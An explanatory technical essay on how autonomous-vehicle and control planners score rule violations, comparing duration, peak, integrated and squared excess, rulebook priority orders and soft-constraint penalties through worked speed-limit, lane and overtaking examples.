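# Quantifying how badly a rule is violated

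## Ways to measure how badly a rule was broken

A violation metric is a function that scores how badly a vehicle or robot breaks a rule. It takes a trajectory, which is the full record of the machine's motion over some period and, if the rule depends on them, its surroundings. It returns zero if the trajectory obeys the rule and otherwise a positive number that is larger for worse violations. A planner, the software that picks a vehicle's path and speed, uses violation metrics to choose between options before the vehicle moves. Testers use them to grade a drive afterwards.

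Both need these measures because rules can conflict. If a delivery van blocks the lane, the car behind it can cross the line or wait. If a pedestrian steps out, the car can brake harder than comfort rules allow or pass closer than clearance rules allow. In such cases no trajectory obeys every rule, so somebody has to decide which one is least bad.

A yes-or-no rule cannot distinguish minor violations from serious ones. Suppose a speed limit scores 0 for obeying and 1 for breaking. This works as long as the planner can find a trajectory that scores 0. When it can't, every option scores 1, so the rule no longer affects the decision. Driving at 51 km/h in a 50 km/h zone for half a second scores the same as driving at 120 km/h for a full minute, and a planner that has already gone slightly over the limit gets no further penalty for going faster. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues rejected the 0/1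 penalty for this reason in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, the paper that introduced rulebooks (sets of rules in order of priority, each rule with its own violation metric).

National road-safety statistics also lose information about how badly a rule was broken. The main European speeding indicator is the share of drivers who keep to the limit. SWOV's *Baseline report KPI speeding* notes that two other figures, the average speed and the speed that 85 percent of drivers do not exceed, help show whether speeding drivers are mostly a little over the limit or a lot.

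*Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) requires only that the score be zero when the rule is obeyed and larger for worse violations. It leaves open how to reduce a whole drive to one number, listing a maximum, an integral over time, a sum and more general norms as candidates. The choice can reverse which of two drives counts as better.

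### Excess, and five quantities built from it

Every metric here starts from the excess, the amount by which the vehicle breaks a limit at one instant. How the excess is defined depends on the rule.

| Rule | Excess e(t) | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | max(0, v(t) − L) | v: speed; L: the limit |
| Lane boundary | max(0, y(t) − b) | y: sideways position of the vehicle's outermost corner; b: position of the line |
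| Minimum clearance | max(0, c − d(t)) | d: gap to the other road user; c: smallest gap the rule allows |

For clearance, then, the excess is a missing distance. The "max(0, …)" matters more than it seems to. It stops good behaviour at one moment from paying for bad behaviour at another, so ten seconds at 40 km/h earn no credit against ten seconds at 60. (Some methods keep the sign and record the margin as well. Temporal logic, a formal language for requirements over time, has a score of this kind called robustness.)

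From the excess come five quantities, which summarise the whole trajectory.

| Quantity | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | D = ∫ 1[e(t) > 0] dt | total time in violation |
| Peak | P = max over t of e(t) | largest excess at any instant |
| Integrated excess | I = ∫ e(t) dt | excess summed over time |
| Violating instants | N = number of samples with e(tₖ) > 0 | duration divided by the step length |
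| Episodes | M = number of unbroken stretches with e(t) > 0 | how many separate times it happened |

The symbol 1[e(t) > 0] equals 1 while the vehicle is breaking the rule and 0 otherwise. A car that hangs 0.4 m over a lane line for 3 s has a duration of 3 s, a peak of 0.4 m and an integrated excess of 1.2 metre-seconds. A car that passes a cyclist at 1.0 m for 2 s, where the rule requires 1.5 m, has a duration of 2 s, a peak of 0.5 m and an integrated excess of 1.0 metre-seconds.

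Metre-seconds mean little to most people, but the integrated excess is easy to interpret for speed. Since speed multiplied by time is distance, it is how much further the car travelled while speeding than it would have at the limit.

Counting episodes suits rules about events. nuPlan (2023), a benchmark that runs planners through simulated traffic, counts a collision once, however many frames it lasts. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) reports the percentage of vehicles that broke rules about sequences of events, such as overtaking on the wrong side or failing to merge in turn. For its other rules, such as safe following distance, it reports violations relative to time.

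### Three drives past a 50 km/h limit

Suppose the limit is 50 km/h. Drive A goes 80 km/h for 2 seconds, drive B goes 55 km/h for 10 seconds, and drive C goes 60 km/h in three separate bursts of 1 second each. All three otherwise keep to the limit, and for simplicity, their speeds change instantly.

| Metric | Drive A | Drive B | Drive C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration (s) | 2 | 10 | 3 | A |
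| Peak (km/h) | 30 | 5 | 10 | B |
| Integrated excess (km/h × s) | 60 | 50 | 30 | C |
| Squared excess over time ((km/h)² × s) | 1800 | 250 | 300 | B |
| Episodes | 1 | 1 | 3 | A and B |

Each drive ranks best on some metric and worst on another. A, the 80 km/h drive, ranks best on duration because it was over the limit for the shortest time. Most people would find that ranking odd, since a car at 80 in a 50 zone is a different hazard from one at 55. C ranks best on integrated excess because its bursts are both short and moderate (it gained about 8 m over a car at the limit, against 17 m for A and 14 m for B), but the same bursts rank it last on episodes.

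The peak doesn't measure how long a violation lasts. Once A has reached 80, staying there for another minute adds nothing to its score. *FixDrive* (2025), a method for repairing the behaviour of automated vehicles, gives an example of this kind of scoring. For a limit of 60 km/h, it takes the smallest value of 60 minus the speed over the whole drive, and gets −30. The score would be the same whether the car spent an instant or an hour at 90 km/h.

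### The power family

Duration, integrated excess and squared excess are members of one family, and the peak sits at its far end. Raise the excess to a power p and sum it over the time in violation:

Vₚ = ∫ e(t)ᵖ dt, over the times when e(t) > 0.

As p shrinks towards 0, any positive number to the power p approaches 1. Every violating instant then counts the same, however large the excess, and Vₚ approaches the duration of the violation. Vₚ is the integrated excess at p = 1 and the squared excess in the table at p = 2.

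For large p the largest excess swamps the rest, and taking the p-th root brings the number back to the scale of the excess. Drive A shows why. Its excess is a constant 30 for 2 s, so the root of V is 2 to the power 1/p, times 30. That gives 60 at p = 1, about 42 at p = 2, about 32 at p = 10 and 30.2 at p = 100. The factor for the 2 seconds fades towards 1 and the peak remains. (Taking the root never changes which drive wins at a given p, only the size of the numbers.)

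Control engineers use measures from various points along this line. *Model predictive control* repeatedly optimises a system's next few moves, and it often turns hard limits into penalties so that a solution always exists. *Handling State and Output Constraints in MPC Using Time-dependent Weights* considers penalties on the worst-case violation, which is at the large-p end. Korda, Gondhalekar and colleagues (2013), in *Stochastic MPC framework for controlling the average constraint violation*, cap the violation averaged over time and let the engineer choose the function that converts each violation into a loss. Setting the loss to 1 for any violation limits how often violations occur, while setting it equal to the excess limits their average size. The average can also give less weight to older violations, unlike the five quantities above.

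Of the three drives, A is best when p is below about 0.37, C is best between about 0.37 and 1.74, and B is best above that. The worst drive changes from B to A at p ≈ 0.90. The ranking does not change at p = 1 or p = 2, which are just the round numbers people tend to pick.

There is a cleaner way to see what the dial does. Say a car has to gain a fixed distance G on the traffic around it, to finish overtaking a truck for instance, and can only do so by exceeding the limit. It can hold a constant excess e for a time G/e. Its score is then

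Vₚ = (G/e) × eᵖ = G × eᵖ⁻¹.

With p below 1, the score falls as e grows, so the metric favours a short, fast burst. With p above 1, the score rises with e, so the metric favours going slightly over for a long time. At p = 1, e cancels out, so both score the same. For G = 60 km/h × s, about 17 m, the car could go 30 km/h over for 2 s or 5 km/h over for 12 s. Integrated excess is 60 for both. Duration is lower for the first (2 against 12), while squared excess is lower for the second (300 against 1800). An engineer who picks squared excess for convenience is therefore also favouring long, slight speeding over short, fast bursts.

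Squaring the size of a violation, e, is convenient, but it has the well-documented side effect of making small violations count for very little. The slope of e² is 2e, which approaches zero as e does, so the smallest violations add almost nothing to the penalty. Driving 1 km/h over the limit counts a thirtieth as much as driving 30 km/h over for the same time under integrated excess, but only a nine-hundredth as much under squares. Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) knowingly accepted this in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*. Their planner handles nine families of driving rules and penalises squared violations, and even its constraints for the top safety rules settle just short of full compliance. A linear penalty with a large enough weight would meet those constraints exactly whenever that is possible. They kept the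 squares because the numerical solver was markedly more reliable with them across 28,131 runs, which is a sound engineering reason but unrelated to how bad a small violation is.

### Comparing trajectories when several rules are in play

When there are several rules, many planners compare trajectories in lexicographic (dictionary) order, where the most important rule decides and a lower rule counts only if all the rules above it tie. In an example from Xiao and colleagues, one trajectory passes too close to a parked car, while two others break nothing more important than lane keeping or the speed limit. The first trajectory therefore loses to both. Lane keeping and the speed limit rank equally, so the other two are compared by their worst score on those rules, and 0.1 beats 0.4. The scheme's appeal and its weakness are both that no gain on a lower rule can make up for a loss on a higher one.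 *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of score pairs (3.005, 100) and (3.006, 2), where the first wins because it is 0.001 lower on the top rule, despite being 98 higher on the second. The choice of metric for the top rule therefore matters a great deal. Continuous metrics like integrated excess rarely tie, so the top rule usually decides the comparison, whereas counts tie very often. If the speed limit ranks first and is measured in episodes, drives A and B tie at 1 and the next rule decides between them; with integrated excess, B beats A and the next rule is irrelevant.

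### Units, sampling and tolerance

Every metric requires a few practical decisions before it can be calculated, and these can change the result as much as the choice of formula.

The first choice is between absolute and relative units. Driving 10 km/h over the limit is a third too fast in a 30 zone but only 8 percent too fast in a 120 zone, and an absolute measure treats the two alike. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) uses a relative scale on which 1 means full compliance. Over 4.4 million data points, its overall score for speed limits was 0.967, even though drivers kept strictly to the limit only a little more than 60 percent of the time. The score was high because most of the excesses were small.

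Units also cause trouble when one score combines several rules. Hajieghrary and colleagues measure collision clearance as a difference of squared distances, in square metres, and distance to the road edge in metres, and they concede that the two are not comparable. The squared form also scores the same shortfall differently depending on the required distance. Being half a metre too close gives 4 − 2.25 = 1.75 m² when the required distance is 2 m, but 9.75 m² when it is 10 m. They propose dividing each violation by its own threshold, which removes the units. Changing units also rescales a score by a factor that depends on the power to which the excess is raised. Switching from km/h to m/s leaves duration unchanged, divides integrated excess by 3.6 and divides squared excess by about 13, so weights tuned in one unit are wrong in the other.

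Then there is the question of what to divide by. nuPlan turns integrated excess into a score between 0 and 1:

score = max(0, 1 − I / (2.23 m/s × length of scenario)).

The constant is about 5 miles per hour. In a 15-second scenario, the longest that nuPlan runs, drive A would score 0.50, B 0.58 and C 0.75. If drive A's two seconds at 80 km/h occurred in a scenario half as long, the score would drop to almost exactly zero, because there would be less lawful driving to offset the same speeding.

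The same thing happens with rules that apply only now and then. Hajieghrary and colleagues report compliance as the share of all 0.1-second steps without a violation, including steps when the rule didn't apply. In a 100-second drive, a car that ignores a stop sign during the only second when the sign applies would score 99 percent. They note the problem and use the figure only to compare planners on identical scenarios, where the problem matters less. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* computes the rate over the full recording and over only the time when the rule applied, and finds the second more expressive.

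Software checks a rule at discrete time steps and counts the steps that violate it. At 0.1 s per step, drives A, B and C have 20, 100 and 30 violating steps; at 0.05 s the counts double for the same drives. Multiplying by the step length gives the duration, and Halder and colleagues similarly divide violation time by the planning horizon so that the result does not depend on the step. Neither correction recovers what happened between samples. For one unbroken episode, the error in duration is less than one step, which is negligible for B's ten seconds but up to 10 percent for one of C's bursts at 0.1 s. With samples two seconds apart, all three of C's bursts could fall between samples, and C would appear to have no violations. Coarse sampling can also miss the true peak, which makes the measured peak too low. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their controllers do not check what happens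 between steps.

The last of these choices is a tolerance for sensor noise, which duration and episode counts need most because they ignore the size of a violation. If a car travels at exactly the 50 km/h limit and its speed sensor errs by up to 0.5 km/h either way, roughly half the readings exceed the limit. Duration then shows about 30 seconds of speeding in every minute, and at ten independent readings a second, the minute contains something like 150 episodes. Over the same minute, integrated excess is only 7 or 8 km/h × s, and the peak is at most 0.5 km/h. Metrics like these, which weigh violations by size, mostly don't need a separate tolerance.

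Ignoring violations below some threshold is the obvious fix, but it makes the score jump at the threshold. nuPlan lets a corner of the car stray up to 0.3 m outside the drivable area, because the box it uses for the car's outline is slightly too big. A car that is 0.29 m outside for the whole scenario loses nothing on this rule, while a car that is 0.31 m outside for a single frame scores zero for the scenario. Subtracting the tolerance from the excess would avoid the jump, but it would also make every real violation look smaller. With a tolerance of 5 km/h subtracted, drive A's integrated excess falls from 60 to 50, C's from 30 to 15, and B's from 50 to 0.

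Simulation tools tend to offer several of these settings together. Foretellix's *Speed Limit Violation*, the manual page for an automatic checker that monitors simulated drives, describes three. The first is a factor that multiplies the limit. At 1.1, a limit of 50 km/h becomes 55, so the checker no longer logs drive B, which never exceeds 55. The second is an exit tolerance, 2 km/h by default, which keeps a violation open until the speed has dropped that far below the threshold. With the factor at 1, if drive C had slowed only to 49 between its bursts, the checker would log one episode instead of three. The third is a delay, which makes the checker ignore violations shorter than a set time. The default is zero, but another edition of Foretellix's *Speed Limit Violation* allows up to 30 seconds. A delay of 1.5 seconds is enough to remove drive C from the log while keeping A and B.

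For each violation, the checker then stores the maximum exceedance, the duration and the average speed. This is sensible for testing because an analyst can choose a metric later and compute several of the scores above from one log. For example, the average speed minus the limit, multiplied by the duration, closely approximates the integrated excess. A planner has to choose a metric first, because it must rank its options before the car moves.

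## A speed limit scored three ways in the first rulebooks paper

The self-driving car company nuTonomy, a subsidiary of the car-parts supplier Aptiv, developed rulebooks to specify how its cars should behave. Censi and colleagues at the company described the method in 2019. The first rule they wrote out was a speed limit, in three versions that lead to quite different driving.

In the first rulebooks paper, each rule is a violation metric, and "any scalar function will do". Engineers can derive the metric from first principles or learn it from data.

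Censi and colleagues care about how the car behaves when it has to break the rule. A conventional planner with hard limits can report that no solution exists. Their planner never does, because a car in a hopeless situation is still moving and must "keep calm and choose the least catastrophic option". For collisions with people, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy that reaches human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid hitting somebody at least slows down as much as it can.

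### Three scores for one limit

The limit in their example is 45 km/h.

| Version | Score for a trajectory |
|---|---|
| 0/1 penalty | 0 if the speed always stays below 45 km/h, otherwise 1 |
| Duration | time spent above 45 km/h |
| Duration × peak | time spent above 45 km/h × (top speed − 45 km/h) |

The paper presents the first version as naïve because, once the car has broken the limit, going even faster doesn't increase the violation. Lower-priority rules then determine its speed. If one of them rewards short travel times, the best trajectory is the fastest one possible.

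The second version makes the car stay below the limit if it can and otherwise minimises the time above it. Censi and colleagues intend this effect, but the version keeps part of the earlier flaw. Each second above the limit counts the same at 46 km/h as at 90, so a car that has some reason to speed usually gets a lower violation score by going faster and so spending less time above the limit.

The third version, duration times peak, also depends on the size of the excess. On a graph of the excess over time, the integrated excess is the area under the curve, while duration times peak is the area of a rectangle as long as the violation and as tall as the curve's highest point. The two areas match only if the excess is constant. Suppose a car drives 1 km/h over the limit for 59 seconds and 20 km/h over for one second. Its integrated excess is 79 km/h × s, but its duration times peak is 60 ×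 20 = 1200, the same as if it had driven 20 km/h over for the full minute. Every violating second adds the peak excess to the score, so after one short spike to 20 km/h over, driving at that speed again adds no more per second than driving 1 km/h over.

### What it takes to gain 20 metres

The earlier overtaking example can also test the rulebook scores. Suppose the car needs to gain 20 m before its lane ends. At 45 km/h it covers 12.5 m each second. Here are three ways to gain the distance, again with instant changes of speed.

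| | 5 m/s over for 4 s | 2 m/s over for 10 s | 1 m/s over for 20 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (km/h) | 63 | 52.2 | 48.6 |
| Road needed (m) | 70 | 145 | 270 |
| 0/1 penalty | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Duration (s) | 4 | 10 | 20 |
| Peak (m/s) | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Duration × peak (m) | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Integrated excess (m) | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Squared excess over time (m²/s) | 100 | 40 | 20 |

The burst again scores better on duration, while the long, slight violation scores better on squared excess and peak. The two options tie on the other three scores. Multiplying duration by the peak removes the preference for the burst but doesn't create one for the long, slight violation, though it looks like a refinement that should make the car gentler.

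None of the three options is the best one available. The duration score keeps improving as the car goes faster (10 m/s over would take 2 seconds), until the engine or another rule limits its speed. Under squared excess, a car that spreads the gain evenly over T seconds scores 400/T, so doubling the length of the violation halves the score. At 0.5 m/s over for 40 seconds, the score is 10 and the car needs 520 m of road. This score has no minimum, so the car does best by speeding for as long as the road allows. The car's behavior therefore depends on its power under the duration metric and on the length of free road under squared excess, neither of which has anything to do with the speed limit.

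The pattern follows from the shape of the curve that turns excess speed into penalty. Driving for one second at 3 m/s over the limit and one second at 1 m/s over gains 4 m, with a squared penalty of 9 + 1 = 10. Driving for two seconds at 2 m/s over gains the same distance, with a penalty of 4 + 4 = 8. Evening out the speed lowers the total because the curve gets steeper as it rises. Going from 3 to 2 removes 5 from the penalty, while going from 1 to 2 adds only 3. Curves like this are called *convex*, and minimizing a convex penalty spreads a violation as thinly as possible.

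A *concave* curve flattens as it rises, so it penalizes the same total excess less when the excess is concentrated. If the penalty is the square root of the excess, the total penalty is 2.83 for the even split, 2.73 for the split into 3 and 1, and 2 for a single second at 4 m/s over. Duration is an extreme case, since its curve jumps to 1 as soon as there is any excess and then stays flat. A straight line is on the border between convex and concave, so integrated excess is the same for all three splits.

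Cars can't change speed instantly, and accounting for this breaks one of the ties. Suppose the speed can change by at most 2 m/s each second. To peak at 5 m/s over the limit, the car now spends 2.5 s speeding up, 1.5 s at the peak and 2.5 s slowing down, so the violation lasts 6.5 s. If it peaks at 1 m/s over, the violation lasts 20.5 s. Duration times peak is 20 plus half the square of the peak, which gives 32.5 m for the first and 20.5 m for the second, so the third rulebook version does favour slight speeding after all. Integrated excess remains 20 m for both. The burst is still shorter, but the violation can't last less than about 6.3 s, a minimum the car reaches by accelerating to 6.3 m/s over and immediately braking.

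These penalties lead to different patterns of violation when a planner uses several of them at once. *Efficient ADMM for Soft-Constrained Quadratic Programs via Generalized Slack Projections* (Schwan, Lew and Plancher, 2026) plans one day of cooling and battery use for a building in 96 steps of 15 minutes. The temperature band of 21 to 24 °C carries a squared penalty, and the schedule strays from it a little over many steps. The 8 kW limit on power from the grid carries a penalty on the peak alone, because the supplier charges for the day's highest demand. After one high peak, more steps at the same level add no penalty, and demand stays high for several steps. Similarly, a car scored only on its top speed cannot improve its score by slowing down afterwards. The battery should stay between 20 and 80 percent charged. Its penalty is the sum of a linear and a squared term, and it breaks its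 limits in only a few places.

### A small violation that always pays

In the 20 m example the car had to speed. More often speeding is merely convenient, and whether the car does it depends on how the planner weighs the rule against the benefit. Many planners add everything up in a single sum. Let each metre gained be worth b points and let w be the weight on the violation. With a squared penalty, a second spent at excess e changes the total cost by

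w × e² − b × e.

This is lowest at e = b / (2w), which is above zero for every finite weight. With b = 1 and w = 1, the best excess is 0.5 m/s, or 1.8 km/h. A weight of 10 reduces it to 0.18 km/h and a weight of 100 to 0.018 km/h. The first small amount of speeding adds almost no penalty but brings the full benefit of b per metre, which is also why the planner built by Hajieghrary and colleagues settles just short of full compliance.

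With a linear penalty, the same second changes the cost by (w − b) × e. If w is larger than b, any speeding raises the cost, so the best excess is zero. If w is smaller, the car should go as fast as everything else allows. The switch is less abrupt when the benefit tapers off at higher speeds, as it normally would. If the benefit is b × e − c × e²/2 for some positive c, the best excess is (b − w)/c, which shrinks steadily as w grows and reaches exactly zero at w = b.

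The threshold is called the *shadow price* of the limit: what the planner would gain, per unit, if the limit were relaxed slightly. A penalty that reproduces a hard limit once its weight passes the shadow price is called *exact*. Zeilinger, Jones and Morari, in *Robust stability properties of soft constrained MPC*, state the condition for model predictive control. If the weights are at least as large as the shadow prices in every state from which the controller can keep to all the limits, it acts exactly as it would under hard limits. Finding the smallest such weight can take too much computation for a large system, so engineers may have to use a cautious upper bound. Exactness also has a benefit for stability. de Oliveira and Biegler (1994), in *Constraint handing and stability properties of model‐predictive control*, compared squared, linear and peak penalties and recommended the linear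 one because it leaves the stability of the unconstrained controller intact.

Experiments with heating and cooling show how much the weight matters. Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026), in *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, ran two controllers that differed only in how they treated the comfort band, one with a hard limit and one with a linear penalty. Over 30 simulated scenarios, weights of 100,000 and 10,000 gave scores within 0.2 percent of the hard limit's score. At 3,000, discomfort rose about sixfold, with a 3 percent saving in energy and carbon. At 1,000, the controller practically stopped maintaining comfort, and its overall score was almost 17 times as bad.

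The weight of 10,000 worked best in those scenarios but was too low for some of 48 new buildings. It did 3.9 percent worse than the hard limit overall and 11.6 percent worse in Phoenix, with no difference in Atlanta, Denver and Singapore. The shadow price varies from building to building and presumably from road to road, so a weight that stops a car from speeding on a quiet street may fail where getting ahead is worth more.

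Obeying the rule isn't always better, though, because the objective favors breaking a rule when obeying it would worsen the overall score more. Chen and colleagues rescored the same runs with comfort at a hundredth of its original weight, and the controller that had sacrificed comfort now beat the hard limit by 28 percent.

An engineer who wants to avoid both marginal violations and indifference between small and large ones can combine the linear and squared penalties. The battery penalty in the electricity schedule does this. Schwan and colleagues chose it because the limits should hold exactly unless breaking them is necessary, and should then be broken only slightly. The comfort score in the heating experiments has a similar shape, linear up to 5 degrees outside the band and squared beyond that. The *Huber* penalty does the reverse, with a squared penalty for small violations and a linear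 one for large violations. It tolerates small violations by design, and Schwan and colleagues use it to discourage abrupt changes in cooling power, which cause wear.

For speed, physics offers a combined curve ready-made. Kinetic energy grows with the square of the speed itself, which is different from the square of the excess. At a limit of 12.5 m/s, the squared speed exceeds the squared limit by

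(12.5 + e)² − 12.5² = 25e + e².

Because of the linear part, even the first km/h over the limit adds a real penalty, so a large enough weight can prevent speeding altogether. The squared part makes the penalty slightly lower for gentler speeding. The three ways to gain 20 m score 600, 540 and 520 in total. Penalising gentler speeding less seems to me a more defensible reason for squaring than convenience, at least where the rule exists to limit the harm of a crash.

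### What strict priority takes out of the problem

All of these trades need an exchange rate between the speed limit and whatever the car gains by breaking it, and a rulebook with strict priorities has none. Censi and colleagues count trajectory x as at least as good as y if, for every rule on which x does worse, there is a higher-ranked rule on which x does better. If the rules are ranked in a single line from most to least important, this becomes the lexicographic order.

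If the speed limit ranks above travel time, a trajectory that stays at or below 45 km/h scores zero on the limit and beats one that exceeds it by 0.018 km/h, however much time the faster one saves. In the weighted sum, this corresponds to an infinite w, for which b / (2w) is zero. The squared penalty then no longer makes slight speeding worthwhile, at least for the sake of lower-ranked rules.

Every metric that is zero for lawful trajectories and positive for all others leads to the same choice if any lawful trajectories remain when the planner reaches the speed limit. The planner works down the list of rules and keeps only the trajectories that do best on each, so at the speed limit it keeps exactly the lawful ones. Duration, peak, squared excess and even the naïve 0/1 penalty all pass the same set to the next rule. They still rank the rejected trajectories differently, but that has no effect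 on the drive.

The metric starts to matter when a higher rule has eliminated every lawful trajectory, or when the design permits some violation, as a tolerance does. Severity bands, which treat a range of scores as equally bad, can have a similar effect.

In one of the nuTonomy experiments, the choice of metric mattered under one set of rules but not under another. The planner is driving at 9.5 m/s when two vehicles suddenly appear about 12 m ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards it. Braking is limited to 3.5 m/s², so a collision is unavoidable. Censi and colleagues first scored any collision by the expected speed at impact. Every option scored above zero, so the choice depended on the metric, and the car swerved into the opposite lane because the longer path left more room to brake. A 0/1 penalty would have produced a tie. They then gave avoiding collisions that would be the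 car's own fault priority over avoiding collisions caused by others. Staying in lane scored zero on the new top rule, so the car stayed in lane, and any other metric for that rule would have given the same result.

Rules of equal rank can still be traded against each other, because a rulebook allows engineers to merge them into a weighted sum. In another experiment, Censi and colleagues summed a penalty for changing lanes too close to a junction and one for turning away from the lane's direction. The planned path changed with the weight on the second penalty. If a squared speed penalty shared a rank with a rule that rewards progress, the planner would again speed a little to make more progress.

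Forced violations also become more likely as a rulebook grows, because each rule ranked above the speed limit is another possible reason to break it. nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules, and the company estimated that complete coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals.

### Short violations against small ones

Ideally, an unavoidable violation would be both short and small. In the 20 m example, the fixed gain makes that impossible. Engineers who control chemical plants ran into the same conflict, but there the machinery itself can be the cause.

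Their typical problem is a disturbance that pushes a temperature or pressure outside its limits when no control action can bring it back at once. The standard reference is *Feasibility issues in linear model predictive control* by Scokaert and Rawlings (1999). Afonso and Galvão describe the two main approaches in *Infeasibility Handling in Constrained MPC*. In the *minimal-time* approach, the controller first drops the limits and computes when the system would return to them anyway. It then requires compliance one step earlier at a time until no solution exists, and uses the last plan that worked. This gives the shortest possible violation but doesn't limit its size, which can be large. The *soft-constraint* approach adds a penalty on the size of the violation to the controller's objective, as in the weighted sums above.

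Afonso and Galvão compare the minimal-time and soft controllers on a simulated vehicle without friction. The vehicle starts at rest at position 1.5, above the position limit of 0.5. Its speed should be at most 0.1 and its acceleration at most 0.01. The minimal-time controller satisfies all the limits sooner than the soft one.

If the control can change continuously, a vehicle that respects the speed limit throughout needs 10 time units to reach a speed of 0.1 and another 5 to cover the rest of the distance. The quickest way to reach a state that satisfies every limit takes about 14.5 units, but the vehicle exceeds its speed limit by up to 22 percent on the way. Speeding therefore shortens the violation of one rule by about half a time unit but adds a violation of another.

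Some machines make the conflict sharper because they first move the wrong way when corrected. A forklift steers with its rear wheels, so to bring its tail back from the right it has to swing the tail further to the right first. Suppose the rear axle is 0.2 m over a line on the right while the forklift drives parallel to the line at 2 m/s, with 2 m between its axles. Let y be the axle's sideways movement back towards the lane. For small steering angles,

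∫ y(t) × e^(−zt) dt = 0, where z is the speed divided by the distance between the axles, here 1 per second.

The factor e^(−zt) shrinks with time, so early movement counts for more than late movement. For the total to be zero, some early movement in the wrong direction has to balance all the later movement in the right one. If the axle is back inside the line for good after T seconds, it must first have swung out by at least another

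0.2 m / (e^(zT) − 1).

That is about 1 cm if the forklift takes 3 seconds, 3 cm if it takes 2, and 12 cm if it takes 1. No controller can avoid this, so the sharp correction scores better than the slow one on duration but worse on peak.

Control engineers call z a *nonminimum-phase zero*. *Continuous-time performance limitations for overshoot and resulted tracking measures* (2011) links such zeros to a related conflict between a system's largest error and its overshoot. For plants that behave like the forklift, *Handling State and Output Constraints in MPC Using Time-dependent Weights* reduces violations by varying the weight on the worst violation over the course of the plan. This makes the controller's predictions match its later behavior, but it can't remove the underlying limit.

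According to Afonso and Galvão, Scokaert and Rawlings offered two ways to settle the matter. One is to penalise the sum of the squared violations instead of the peak, in order to shorten the violations. Squaring can favour shorter violations than the peak does, because the peak ignores duration, even though squares favoured the longest violation in the 20 m example. The other is to minimise the time first and use the peak only to choose among equally short violations, which amounts to a small lexicographic order inside a single rule. This avoids needlessly large peaks, but the car that has to gain 20 m would still take the burst, because its options differ in duration.

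## Time spent in violation as the score for lane rules

Software that checks lane rules often labels the car's position at each moment, such as right or left lane, on or off the sidewalk, without measuring how far the car is over the line. Peak and integrated excess can't be calculated without that distance, but duration can, so planners built on labels tend to score the time spent in the wrong place.

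*Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2013) describes an early planner of this kind, for cars that can reach their destination only by breaking a rule, for example because something blocks their lane. The planner's violation metric is called the *level of unsafety*.

### Deleting the illegal part of a drive

The metric first cuts a drive into segments, with a new segment whenever a label changes. It then looks for segments whose deletion would leave a lawful drive. Several sets of segments may do the job, and the score is the cost of the cheapest:

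λ = min over I of Σ dᵢ × w, summed over the segments i in I.

Here dᵢ is the duration of segment i, w is the rule's weight, and I can be any set of segments whose removal leaves a sequence that obeys the rule.

A car drives for 4 s in the right lane, 3 s in the opposite lane and another 3 s in the right lane. The rule is to stay in the right lane at all times, and its weight w is 1. Deleting the 3 s in the opposite lane leaves a drive that obeys the rule, with a penalty of 3. Deleting all 10 s would also work, since an empty drive breaks no rules, but the penalty would be 10. The level of unsafety is the smaller penalty, 3. For any rule that forbids being in a certain place, the smallest deletion that works is the time spent there, so the score is that time multiplied by w.

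The definition also covers rules about sequences of events, which have no obvious excess to measure. For example, overtaking on the right means being behind another car, then alongside it on the right, then in front. Suppose these stages last 10, 2 and 20 seconds. Deleting any one stage breaks the sequence, so the least time that must be deleted is the 2 seconds spent alongside.

To find the best trajectory, the planner turns each rule into a *finite automaton*, a simple machine that reads the labels in order and rejects a drive that breaks the rule. It then adds transitions that let the machine continue after a violation, with a penalty of w times the duration of that step. The planner samples positions at random, joins them with curves the car can drive, and searches for the route to the goal with the lowest penalty. Duration suits this search because the penalty for a route is the sum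 of the penalties for its pieces. The planner adds up the penalties within each priority class and compares routes by these totals in lexicographic order, with travel time last. Reyes Castro and colleagues sketch a proof that the result converges to the best trajectory as the number of samples grows.

### The simulated car that stayed on the wrong side

In Reyes Castro and colleagues' simulations, a car drives at constant speed around a small road network with obstacles. Staying off the sidewalk is the most important rule, followed by not crossing solid centre lines. The lowest class contains the rules against travelling in the wrong direction (weight 1) and crossing dotted centre lines (weight 10).

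With no rules, the car cut across the sidewalk and arrived after 88.3 units of time. With the sidewalk and direction rules, the trip took 122.3 units, 46.4 of them in the wrong direction. The car pulled out around one obstacle, returned to its lane and pulled out again for the next. Adding the rule about dotted lines raised the score of this path to 87.4. The planner then chose a path that scored 84.1, on which the car stayed in the oncoming lane between the two obstacles.

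The weights explain the change. Returning to the right lane between obstacles takes two extra crossings, which add 20 to the total, so it lowers the total only if the car can then spend more than 20 units of time there. The reported totals fit four crossings on the old path and two on the new one (to within a point), which would put the time between the obstacles at about 17 units. With a crossing weight of 8 instead of 10, the car would have returned to the right lane.

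This trade-off depends heavily on speed. If the unit is a second, a car travels 56 m in 20 units at 10 km/h but 278 m at 50 km/h. At 50 km/h, a car with these weights would therefore drive well over 200 m on the wrong side of a city street to avoid crossing a dotted line twice.

In another simulation, the planner chose a much longer trip to reduce its violation score, because travel time comes last. After 60 seconds of computing, it had a path that scored 28.3 in the lowest class and zero in the others. After 120 seconds, it had reduced the 28.3 to 1.6 with a trip of 215.8 units.

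Reyes Castro and colleagues also ran the planner on an autonomous golf cart at the National University of Singapore, at about 10 km/h. The cart pulled into the oncoming lane to pass a stalled car, then returned to its own lane, even though the shortest route around the curve ran through the oncoming lane.

### Depth is free, and speed pays

A second spent 0.1 m inside the opposite lane adds as much to the score as a second spent 3 m inside it. The labels also depend on a single point, the car's position. If that point is on the car's centreline, a car 1.8 m wide can extend 0.9 m over the lane line before its score rises.

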